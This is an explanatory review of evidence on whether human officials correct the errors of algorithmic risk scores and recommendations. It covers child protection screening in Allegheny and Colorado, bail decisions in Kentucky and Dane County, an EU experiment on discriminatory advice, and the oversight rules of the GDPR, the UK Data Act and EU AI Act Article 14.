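In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report of suspected abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The score reflects how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home and how likely someone is to report the family again. Call screeners see it when they decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the software displayed a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

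The fault caused some database queries to return zeros for records that existed, so the software calculated some scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to screeners. Most were the same or very close, but some differed widely.

This made the fault a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control vary something they would otherwise have to vary themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare reports with the same displayed score but different corrected scores. Screeners who relied only on the displayed score would have investigated these reports equally often, whatever their corrected scores.

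Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because after investigators visited the families, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated reports less often than correctly scored ones only when the displayed score was in the highest band. When the software wrongly displayed the mandatory label, they still investigated 57% of reports, compared with 66% of all reports with the label.

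The 57% figure is not a rate of automation bias, because nobody knows how often screeners would have investigated the same families without the label. The researchers could not recreate the fault for reports made before the tool existed. Screeners investigated about 45% of all reports, but the families with false labels may have been riskier than average even after their scores were corrected. A label was "false" only by comparison with the corrected score, so a family that should have scored 17 may still have needed a visit.

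Besides the score, the screeners had the allegations from the call, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the information missing from the calculation. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this helped, and they question whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

In another of their comparisons, screeners investigated about the same share of reports that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests the displayed score had no influence. Yet screeners had investigated 58% of such reports before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, which is odd if they ignored the tool. Perhaps using it led them to give more weight to a family's history in every case. There may also have been too few badly underestimated reports to show an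 effect.

### Did a score help child protection teams in Colorado?

Allegheny's before-and-after figures could reflect other changes in the office. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem with a randomized trial in a large Colorado county, which covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child within two years. The teams did not have to look at the score, but they did in at least 73% of decisions.

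The teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the score. But children in the group with scores were 6 percentage points less likely to go to hospital with an injury afterwards, a 29% reduction.

The teams did not achieve this by investigating more children with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest that they paid more attention to information the score left out, such as what was new in the current allegation, and to which adult had custody. This is close to the opposite of automation bias. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new report.

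The agency had prepared its staff unusually well. Workers had helped design the tool, knew what it left out, and had trained on examples in which the score alone would mislead them. Agencies that introduce a score without this preparation may not get the same result.

In the trial, teams with the score also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a measurable increase in harm. This finding is less certain than the overall fall in injuries because only 3.6% of the children, about 170, were recorded as Black. The researchers also had not planned to restrict the hospital analysis to children reported in the trial's first year, although results were similar in the full sample.

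### Kentucky judges and a recommendation for leniency

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. In 2018, Megan Stevenson published the first study of the reform. She found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people before trial. Even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Judges had already been receiving information about each defendant's risk, but the law also introduced a recommendation not to require money bail, which a defendant has to post to leave jail, if the risk score was below 14. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. She compared how bail decisions changed for defendants below 14 with how they changed for defendants at 14 or above, for whom the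 state made no recommendation.

Judges became 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for defendants with the recommendation. For defendants just below the cut-off, Albright's 2024 paper reports a relative increase of about 50%, while the revised abstract reports 30–40%. Part of the increase may have come from some judges starting to use risk information they had ignored before the law. Albright estimates that judges had consulted this information in about 81% of cases. Allowing for this lowers the estimated effect near the cut-off from 7.6 to 6.2 percentage points.

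Judges changed their decisions even when the recommendation could hardly have given them any new information. Defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had none of the risk factors in the score were obviously low-risk. Judges had waived money bail for 66% of them before the law, and the recommendation raised this share by 14 to 15 percentage points.

Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright argues that those who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since judges may also have felt obliged to do what the legislature wanted.

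### Why did white defendants benefit more?

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with scores below 14 were about equally likely to avoid money bail. The recommendation raised the share who avoided it by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Albright directly estimates the difference between these increases at 8 points, with an interval from about 1 to 15.

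Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had followed every recommendation to waive money bail and required it from everyone else, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

Most of this racial gap, which resembles selective adherence to a stereotype, arose because some judges followed the recommendation more than others. When Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded to the recommendation, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, for defendants of both races.

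Suppose one judge follows every recommendation and sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants, while another ignores every recommendation and sees 50 of each. Neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently, but 90 of the 140 white defendants (64%) have the judge who follows the recommendations, compared with 10 of the 60 Black defendants (17%).

Stevenson's study supports the same conclusion. According to Albright, the law had no remaining effect on racial disparities once Stevenson allowed courts to follow different trends over time. Race could still matter indirectly. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed counties may see the recommendation as giving them less political cover.

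Judges sentencing people for felonies have also departed from algorithmic advice in systematic ways. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk assessments, but that their departures from the advice suggested they had goals other than the tool's. In Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. The published article reports no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. According to Albright, the article also suggests that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

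### A randomized trial in Dane County

The Kentucky studies rely on comparisons before and after a law, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether a judge saw a risk score at a defendant's first hearing. The assignments ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019 (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025). A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made the assignment of scores essentially random (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

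The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the predictions into a recommendation of cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The judge also had other information and could ignore the recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest published results, based on 1,891 first arrests. It compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, even when the judge had not seen them. The table uses the counts from an earlier version (2024).

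| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% (659 of 943) | 75.5% (716 of 948) |
| Agreed when it was cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Agreed when it was a signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Imposed cash bail | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it. This hardly changed how many defendants had to pay cash bail, but it probably changed which ones did.

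It is harder to find out whether the judge's decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as an error to impose cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who then commits one.

Random assignment solves this problem for comparisons between the two groups, because both should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Suppose there are 700 such people in every 1,000. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of them without the tool and 580 with it, the tool has spared 20 people unnecessary cash bail. The answer would still be 20 if the true total were 750, so the researchers don't need to know it. In general:

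change in error rate = change in share given a signature bond who commit a new crime − change in share given a signature bond who do not

The tool produced no significant change in the judge's error rate. Nor did the judge become significantly better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Replacing the judge with the tool would not have helped either, because the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge is the better choice for anyone who considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after a signature bond. At lower ratios, the data do not clearly show which is better. The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model much weaker than current ones, the same information as the tool, and it too was harsher than the judge.

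Ben-Michael and colleagues call these data interim. Grimon and Mills add that the trial evaluated only one judge, and another might use the same tool better or worse. A related trial in Utah could help explain why judges reject advice. According to *Triage Score* (2026), judges in four counties there made their initial bail decisions from paper files, without a live hearing. The researchers obtained the police affidavits and other material in those files, so they can look for evidence that the judge saw but the score omitted.

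### What does an override rate reveal?

The Dane County judge agreed with 75.5% of the recommendations the judge saw and overrode the rest. The judge also agreed with 69.9% of recommendations without seeing them, so most of the agreement was not due to deference. Spanish police kept VioGén's scores in 95% of cases, but without a similar comparison, that rate doesn't show how often they deferred to the tool.

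The judge's error rate was about the same with and without the tool, so the auditor also couldn't treat the overrides, a quarter of all recommendations, as evidence of good judgement. Checking what happened afterwards would help assess only some of them. The court can see whether the 162 people who received a signature bond against the tool's advice committed new crimes, but not what the 70 people who received cash bail against its advice would have done with a signature bond.

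Override rates also depend on how strict the tool is compared with the official. The Dane County judge rejected 48% of recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond. *Risk Assessment as Policy* cites a similar pattern among other judges, who overrode more than half of detention recommendations and 12% of release recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac found the reverse among sentencing judges, who overrode 57% of recommendations to divert an offender and 27% of recommendations against diversion. If Dane County's tool recommended cash bail only for the most dangerous defendants, the judge would probably override it less often, even with no more trust in it.

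Officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains immigrants, almost never overrode their tool's recommendations to detain someone. *Risk Assessment as Policy* suggests that they may have lacked the independence to decide otherwise. They probably disagreed with more of these recommendations than they overrode, and they may not have trusted the tool. When officers lack that independence, changing a tool's recommendations can change an agency's policy without any public announcement.

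### Where do field and survey results agree?

Both kinds of evidence suggest that recommendations usually have a moderate influence. Seeing a recommendation made the Dane County judge 3 to 8 percentage points more likely to choose the recommended option, depending on the option. The corresponding increases among Dutch police officers were 8 and 13 points.

Findings from Greece and Allegheny also agree to some extent that officials under-correct harsh errors. Greek teachers corrected only about half of the error in a grade that was too low, and Allegheny's screeners were worse at catching risk scores that were too high than scores that were too low. The reasons may differ, because a screener who is unsure about a child's safety has good reason to send an investigator anyway, while a teacher has no such reason to leave a grade too low.

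The field studies provide little evidence that individual officials apply the same advice more harshly to minorities. In Allegheny, investigations of children who qualified for the mandatory label rose slightly more for white children than for Black children. In Colorado, the score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children. The racial gap in Kentucky came mostly from differences between judges. A survey experiment like the Dutch one would miss such a gap, because random assignment gives every type of official about the same mix of names.

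Surveys remain the better evidence on whether officials defer to algorithms more than to people, because none of these field studies compared an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a human.

Field studies capture the effects of blame and authority better than surveys do. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions about defendants they already knew were low-risk, apparently because a recommendation made leniency safer for them or because the legislature had asked for it. A survey would probably miss this effect, since respondents face no blame if a hypothetical defendant commits a crime.

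## Can the law rely on human reviewers to correct algorithmic errors?

The law cannot safely assume that human reviewers will correct a system's errors. Reviewers catch some errors, but they also reject correct outputs, and a reviewer who shares the system's bias can make decisions less accurate than the system's own. European and British law mostly requires that someone be able to reject an output, without requiring evidence that they do it well. In a European Commission experiment, bankers and recruiters followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair.

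### What do the laws require?

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as will often be the case in government, that law must provide suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them.

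Decision aids normally fall outside Article 22 because an official makes the final decision. Human review has two legal functions, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), which covers the similar British rules: it helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is a duty in its own right. The first function gives an agency a reason to include a reviewer even if that person corrects very little. The Dutch benefits office avoided the restrictions on automated decisions because officials reviewed the flagged applications, even though they could not see why the model had flagged them.

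Regulators have tried to close this loophole. In *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) cite guidance from EU data protection authorities under which human review is a "token gesture" unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a case about airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice also held that officers who review automated matches need clear and precise rules. But an official can meet all these requirements and still accept every score.

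In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When such a decision uses personal data and significantly affects someone, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform that person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act restricts these decisions mainly when they use sensitive data, such as health data.

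The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider how far the decision was based on profiling, and ministers can decide by regulation whether involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases. The data protection regulator's guidance on the new rules, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), was still a draft in March 2026.

British police can withhold safeguards like those in Article 22C for reasons such as public security, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The reviewer then matters more than usual, because the person affected may not know there is anything to contest. The standard is lower still for the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the rules on "entirely automated" processing if a human merely has an opportunity to accept,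 reject or influence them.

The EU's AI Act covers decision aids directly. Its rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output, and override it or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

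These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias and says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it. It does not mention selective adherence or the rejection of good advice, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch. Corrêa and colleagues find other gaps. The developer chooses the oversight measures but may know little about the office that will use them, and the Act does not require the developer and the office to cooperate before the system goes into service. Article 14 also does not explicitly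 require organisational measures, so a system with an excellent override button could be used in a police station where one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

### What has to be true for review to work?

A law that relies on reviewers to correct errors makes four assumptions about them, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Assumption | What researchers need to measure | An example of the evidence |
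|---|---|---|
| Reviewers notice errors | How often they detect outputs known to be wrong | Allegheny's call screeners spotted many scores that were too low but fewer that were too high |
| They reject wrong advice | How often they follow wrong advice, compared with their error rate without it | West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time |
| They keep right advice | How often they override outputs known to be correct | The Dane County judge did not become significantly better at choosing which recommendations to reject |
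| They make different errors from the system | Whether both are wrong in the same cases, using judgements recorded before the advice | Very little evidence from officials |

To correct an algorithm's error, an official must notice it and then reject it. Training officials to detect errors will not help if they lack the independence to act on what they find, as may have been true of the American immigration officers. An official with the authority to reject errors will still miss them if he or she never opens the file.

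Selective adherence threatens the fourth assumption most. A second opinion is valuable because it can be right when the first is wrong. If a model was trained on past police records and the officer learned from the same cases on the street, the model may predict that the robber will take the motorway and the officer may expect the same, so the officer's agreement adds little.

The source effect, which was central to the Dutch teacher experiments, is useful for deciding whether to replace a human adviser with a system, but measuring it does not directly test any of these assumptions.

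### How review can add errors

Suppose a system assesses 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. It flags 60 honest claims as fraudulent and passes 40 fraudulent ones. The official who reviews its output expects claimants to cheat, so the false flags look plausible. The official catches 20% of the false flags and 70% of the missed frauds, but also overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs.

| | System alone | After review |
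|---|---|---|
| Honest claims that the system wrongly flagged | 60 | 48 |
| Fraudulent claims that the system wrongly passed | 40 | 12 |
| Correct outputs that the official wrongly overrode | 0 | 45 |
| All errors | 100 | 105 |

The official corrects 40 errors and makes 45 new ones. Of the 60 system errors that remain, 48 (80%) are false flags, compared with 60% of system errors before the review.

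The effect on honest claimants could be much worse than the change in total errors. If the same suspicion causes the 45 wrong overrides, all of them will be refusals of honest claims that the system had passed. The number of honest people refused a benefit then rises from 60 to 93, although total errors rise by only five.

An official may well satisfy the law if they have the authority to change decisions and use it to override the system in 85 of 1,000 cases. An auditor who looked only at the number of overrides would have no reason to suspect a problem.

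Review reduces the number of errors only if:

share of wrong outputs caught × number of wrong outputs > share of correct outputs overridden × number of correct outputs

In this example, the official corrects 40% of the 100 wrong outputs, or 40, and wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct ones, or 45. The official would have to wrongly override fewer than 4.4% of correct outputs to reduce the total number of errors.

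A more accurate system makes the condition harder to meet. If the system got only 20 of the 1,000 claims wrong, an official who still caught 40% of its errors would correct eight. Wrongly overriding 5% of the 980 correct outputs would add 49 errors, so review would raise the total from 20 to 61. If an agency upgrades its software and keeps the same review process, review that used to reduce errors may therefore start to increase them.

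Counting all errors equally is a simplification. If a missed fraud did far more damage than a wrongly refused claim, this official might be worth keeping, because the number of missed frauds falls from 40 to 12. In child protection, many people would accept several unnecessary visits to prevent one missed case of serious abuse. An agency has to decide how much each kind of error matters before it can tell whether its reviewers are helping.

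### Can reviewers stop a biased system from discriminating?

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy. Half worked in human resources and half in banking, and none were public officials. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

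The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks a few months earlier. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to give back. The human resources professionals then chose whom to hire for the addition task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

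Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Some of the professionals also saw grades from a machine-learning system that predicted performance. A "generic" system, shown to 477 people, used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. A "fair" system, shown to 474, used neither. The other 460 chose without a system. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

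Neither system had much influence. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The grades did have some effect, which remained after the researchers accounted for what participants could see about the applicants. The fair system's grades had no more influence than the generic system's.

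Without any system, participants slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. They also favoured applicants from their own country. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants remained biased against Italians. With the generic system, participants chose fewer Italians and more men. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the gender result inconsistently. They write in their summary that the generic system introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed analysis they report that it reduced the bias against men and produced a bias against women among male participants.

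The warning about discrimination seems to have had very little effect. Participants with the generic system followed its grades as much as the others followed the fair system's, and rated it just as fair. This is discouraging for Article 14, which relies on overseers understanding a system's limitations. However, the generic system was also more accurate, and participants earned money for accuracy, so some may have understood the warning and decided that the extra money mattered more.

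### Did the professionals ignore the advice or follow it?

The Commission's public summaries of the experiment appear to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their own discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were just as likely to follow a system's advice whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair.

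Both descriptions fit the data. The 2024 summary describes how little influence the systems had, and the 2025 summary compares one system with the other. Even that small influence was enough to make Italians less likely to be chosen, but someone who read only the 2024 summary might conclude that a biased system can do no harm because people ignore it. The 2025 summary, read alone, might wrongly suggest that the professionals deferred to whatever they saw.

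The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, attributes the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The experiment cannot establish algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because no participant received the same advice from a human. The professionals may have preferred their own judgement to any advice, whether from a human or an algorithm.

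Its evidence on selective adherence is also weaker than the researchers suggest. Before making choices, participants stated which gender and nationality they preferred. Those who preferred Italians chose more Italians, but this preference had about the same effect with either system as with no system. If people had followed the generic system mainly when it matched their preferences, it should have had more influence on those who already preferred Germans, widening the gap between the two groups' choices.

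Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own. This can happen without selective adherence because, as in the Dutch police experiment, people who already favour the recommended option will choose it more often even if they never look at the recommendation. The report also gives two incompatible accounts of how participants' nationality mattered. In one passage, the generic system turned Italian participants against Italian applicants more than it turned German participants against them, and in another it influenced the Germans more.

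The results are clearer on whether reviewers keep good advice. The table compares the chosen applicants' performance with how the recommended applicants would have performed.

| | No system | Generic system | Fair system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average repayment on a loan of 100, chosen applicants | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Average repayment, recommended applicants | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Average number of correct sums, chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
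| Average number of correct sums, recommended applicants | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The professionals without a system did no better than random choice, and neither system helped. Following every recommendation would have increased the bankers' average repayment by about 10 with the generic system and 8 with the fair one. These estimates may be too high, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on. Even so, the professionals rejected a lot of useful advice.

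These figures also show that the experiment tested something other than catching mistakes, because the generic system's advice was discriminatory but, on average, good for participants' earnings. An employer that wants its staff to reject such advice is asking them to give up some accuracy for fairness. That is harder than correcting an obvious error, and the employer would have to make clear that it really wants them to do so.

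In interviews with 13 of the professionals, most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI. They generally put company policy ahead of their own idea of fairness. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people". They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

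Several interviewees thought they could judge an applicant as a whole, and wrongly believed that the system only added up separate characteristics. It could also take combinations of characteristics into account. The researchers suspect that their simplified explanations encouraged this mistake. A reviewer who misunderstands how a system works may override it in the cases where it is most useful. The interviews can't show how common the misunderstanding was, because few people took part and all of them had volunteered.

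Public officials might have behaved differently from these participants. Many have a legal duty to treat people equally, and none earns a bonus for choosing people who add quickly. But officials also face pressure to put their organisation's goals first, as when the Dutch benefits office applied its rules strictly to prevent abuse.

### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment in American criminal justice and Allegheny County's child protection tool. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human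 review".

Green first argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and those that discuss the evidence mostly raise concerns, particularly that people rely too much on algorithms. Green finds this striking because governments often promote the algorithms themselves as "evidence-based".

Ineffective oversight is worse than none. If a legislature believes that officials will catch an algorithm's errors, it may approve a system it would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who accepted the output, so oversight policies protect the people who chose the system more than the people it affects.

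The evidence since 2022 supports a cautious version of the first step. An agency cannot assume good oversight, since the Dane County judge made about as many errors with a risk score as without one. But some officials oversee systems well. Allegheny's screeners caught many wrong scores, and in Colorado children suffered fewer injuries when child protection teams could see a score. The phrase "cannot reliably" is fair as a warning about oversight in general but too pessimistic about offices that prepare their staff well.

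The second step is harder to test, because a survey of policies cannot show whether governments would have rejected the same systems without a promise of human review. The Dutch benefits case is a partial example, because the presence of a reviewer changed which legal restrictions applied. But having a reviewer did not protect the agency from blame for long, since the data protection authority fined the finance minister and the government fell.

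Green proposes a two-stage process called institutional oversight, rather than banning government algorithms or leaving them unsupervised. In the first stage, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that people can oversee the system as planned and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Adding a human reviewer does not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and cannot use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the case and a democratic process has approved it.

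Under this test, Dane County would struggle to justify its tool, while the Colorado county could cite a randomized trial. But that county got this evidence by using the score for about half of the households, so a strict ban on unproven systems would have prevented the trial that proved the score's value. Green's proposal would probably need a separate, limited approval for experiments, with a date on which the agency must stop if the results are poor.

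Democratic approval also has weaknesses. Kentucky's legislature made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions, but the reform changed little in the long run and benefited white defendants more. Public review would be most useful if it forced an agency to publish error rates that outsiders could check.

Delay can also do harm. When an agency rejects an algorithm because nobody has shown that officials can oversee it, the same officials go on deciding without it. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Waiting for proof will leave some people with worse decisions if a particular system is that good, but will protect them if it is as faulty as many of the systems Green criticises. How much proof to demand therefore depends partly on how bad the current decisions are, which agencies seldom measure.

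### Are there other reasons to keep a human reviewer?

Corrêa and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on a system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, and that relying on automation can erode the skills they need. They still consider oversight crucial to governing AI, partly because they think it has purposes besides correcting errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price similarly describe several roles for humans in the loop, including protecting people's dignity and stepping in when a system fails.

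One purpose of human review is to let people contest a decision. Both the GDPR and the UK's Article 22C pair human intervention with this right. Someone who contests a decision can supply facts that the system never had, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter, and tell the reviewer where to look for the mistake. This makes the reviewer's task easier than finding ten errors in 100 files. Most of the experiments on automation bias test routine checking, so they do not show how well officials handle such complaints.

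A right to contest decisions only helps people who know that a decision was wrong and have the means to fight it. Nobody will contest a benefit they were wrongly granted, and a woman whom the police classify as low-risk may not learn that the score was too low until her husband attacks her again. Agencies would need another way to find these errors.

The argument from dignity is that a person should be able to have a human consider their circumstances, even if a machine would reach the right answer more often. Corrêa and colleagues make a related case for empathy. A teacher who speaks to a failing student may learn that the student has a learning disability or is caring for siblings, and can then extend a deadline, whereas a system that has only the student's marks cannot take those circumstances into account.

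Experiments on accuracy cannot refute a claim about how a state ought to treat people, but they are still relevant to it, because a reviewer who accepts every score without opening the file has not considered anyone's circumstances. The discretion that lets reviewers show empathy also allows favouritism. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment used their discretion partly to choose their own compatriots, and officials may sympathise more easily with people like themselves.

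Dignity also cannot justify every claim that lawmakers make for oversight. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Fundamental rights in the EU include dignity, so the argument from dignity is compatible with the article, but whether oversight prevents physical harm is a factual question.

Corrêa and colleagues add that oversight keeps someone accountable, since courts cannot hold an AI system liable. A person can compensate a victim and has a reason to avoid causing harm. Green fears that this same arrangement will make junior staff take the blame. Corrêa and colleagues share some of that concern, and describe the individual overseer as the last and weakest link in the chain. Holding the agency and whoever chose the system liable would preserve accountability without making an official answer for errors they had no realistic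 chance of catching.

Finally, a human reviewer might prevent rare but disastrous failures. Article 14 provides for this by requiring that overseers be able to detect unexpected behaviour and stop the system. One call screener who notices and reports a software fault like Allegheny's can get it fixed for every later family. The example of the invented benefit office leaves out this advantage because it counts each case separately.

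But people are worst prepared for rare failures. The students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator often missed events that their usually reliable aid failed to announce. Corrêa and colleagues describe a similar "hand-off problem", in which people perform badly when they suddenly have to take over from a system that normally runs by itself.

A reviewer whose main job is to catch disasters should also override the system only on strong evidence. The benefit official did harm by changing 45 ordinary decisions that the system had got right. If the official had intervened only when the file plainly contradicted the output, they might have caught fewer than 40 errors but still reduced the agency's total mistakes.

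## Which changes to the review process have been tested?

Researchers have tested warnings, accountability, judging a case before seeing the advice, and combining a person's judgement with the system's. Students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong prompts. Judging first did not significantly improve lay people's final verdicts when the advice was wrong. Few of these tests involved officials. The main exception is a study in which public managers and an AI assessed the same job candidates. There is still no good evidence that any change in procedure reduces selective adherence.

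### Do training and warnings help?

The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and the simplest way to make them aware is to tell them about it. A second flight simulator study in Skitka's report to NASA tested this with 144 students. The aid again missed six events and gave six false prompts. Some students flew alone and others flew in pairs, in which the co-pilot helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems.

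The experimenters told a third of the crews that they could check the aid's prompts against the gauges and map, and told another third that they had to check them. They told the remaining crews that they had to check and also explained omission and commission errors to them. Crews who heard this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six false prompts, compared with 3.31 for crews who were only told they had to check and 3.84 for crews who were told they could check.

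Skitka concludes that the explanation worked and that the order to check did not. The two together seem to have cut commission errors by about a third. But there were only about 32 crews in each group, and the standard deviations in the report suggest that the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the explanation added to the order.

Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every prompt nor adding a second person made a detectable difference. The second-person result is only weak evidence against the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match, because the co-pilots watched the same screen as the pilots and had other work to do. None of the changes reduced omission errors, although students had been told in training to keep watching the instruments when the aid gave no prompt.

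A warning about a specific system can also help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to play clinicians and classify tissue samples as healthy or diseased, based on which colour of cell was more common. They had help from an AI whose mistakes were always of the same kind. Telling students that it was wrong 20% of the time reduced their tendency to follow its mistakes more than telling them that it was right 80% of the time.

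The students then classified 25 samples without the AI. The same researchers had earlier found that people keep making a biased AI's mistakes after they stop using it, and the warning reduced this too. But in another of their experiments, people who were warned and then used the AI still made more errors than people who never had its help. An agency that introduces a faulty system with a good warning may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't introduce it.

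Warnings did little to help the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. One difference is that the students could see the right answer by looking at the cells, while a recruiter cannot see who will be good at sums. Someone who knows a system is often wrong, but cannot tell when, can only trust all its outputs less.

These warnings target automation bias. They may not reduce selective adherence and could make it easier, because officials who have heard that the system makes mistakes can use that as an excuse to reject advice they dislike.

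### Does it help to make people account for their decisions?

People who expect to have to justify a decision may look harder for objections before making it. Psychologists call this expectation pre-decisional accountability. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied two groups of participants and proposed it as a remedy for automation bias in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

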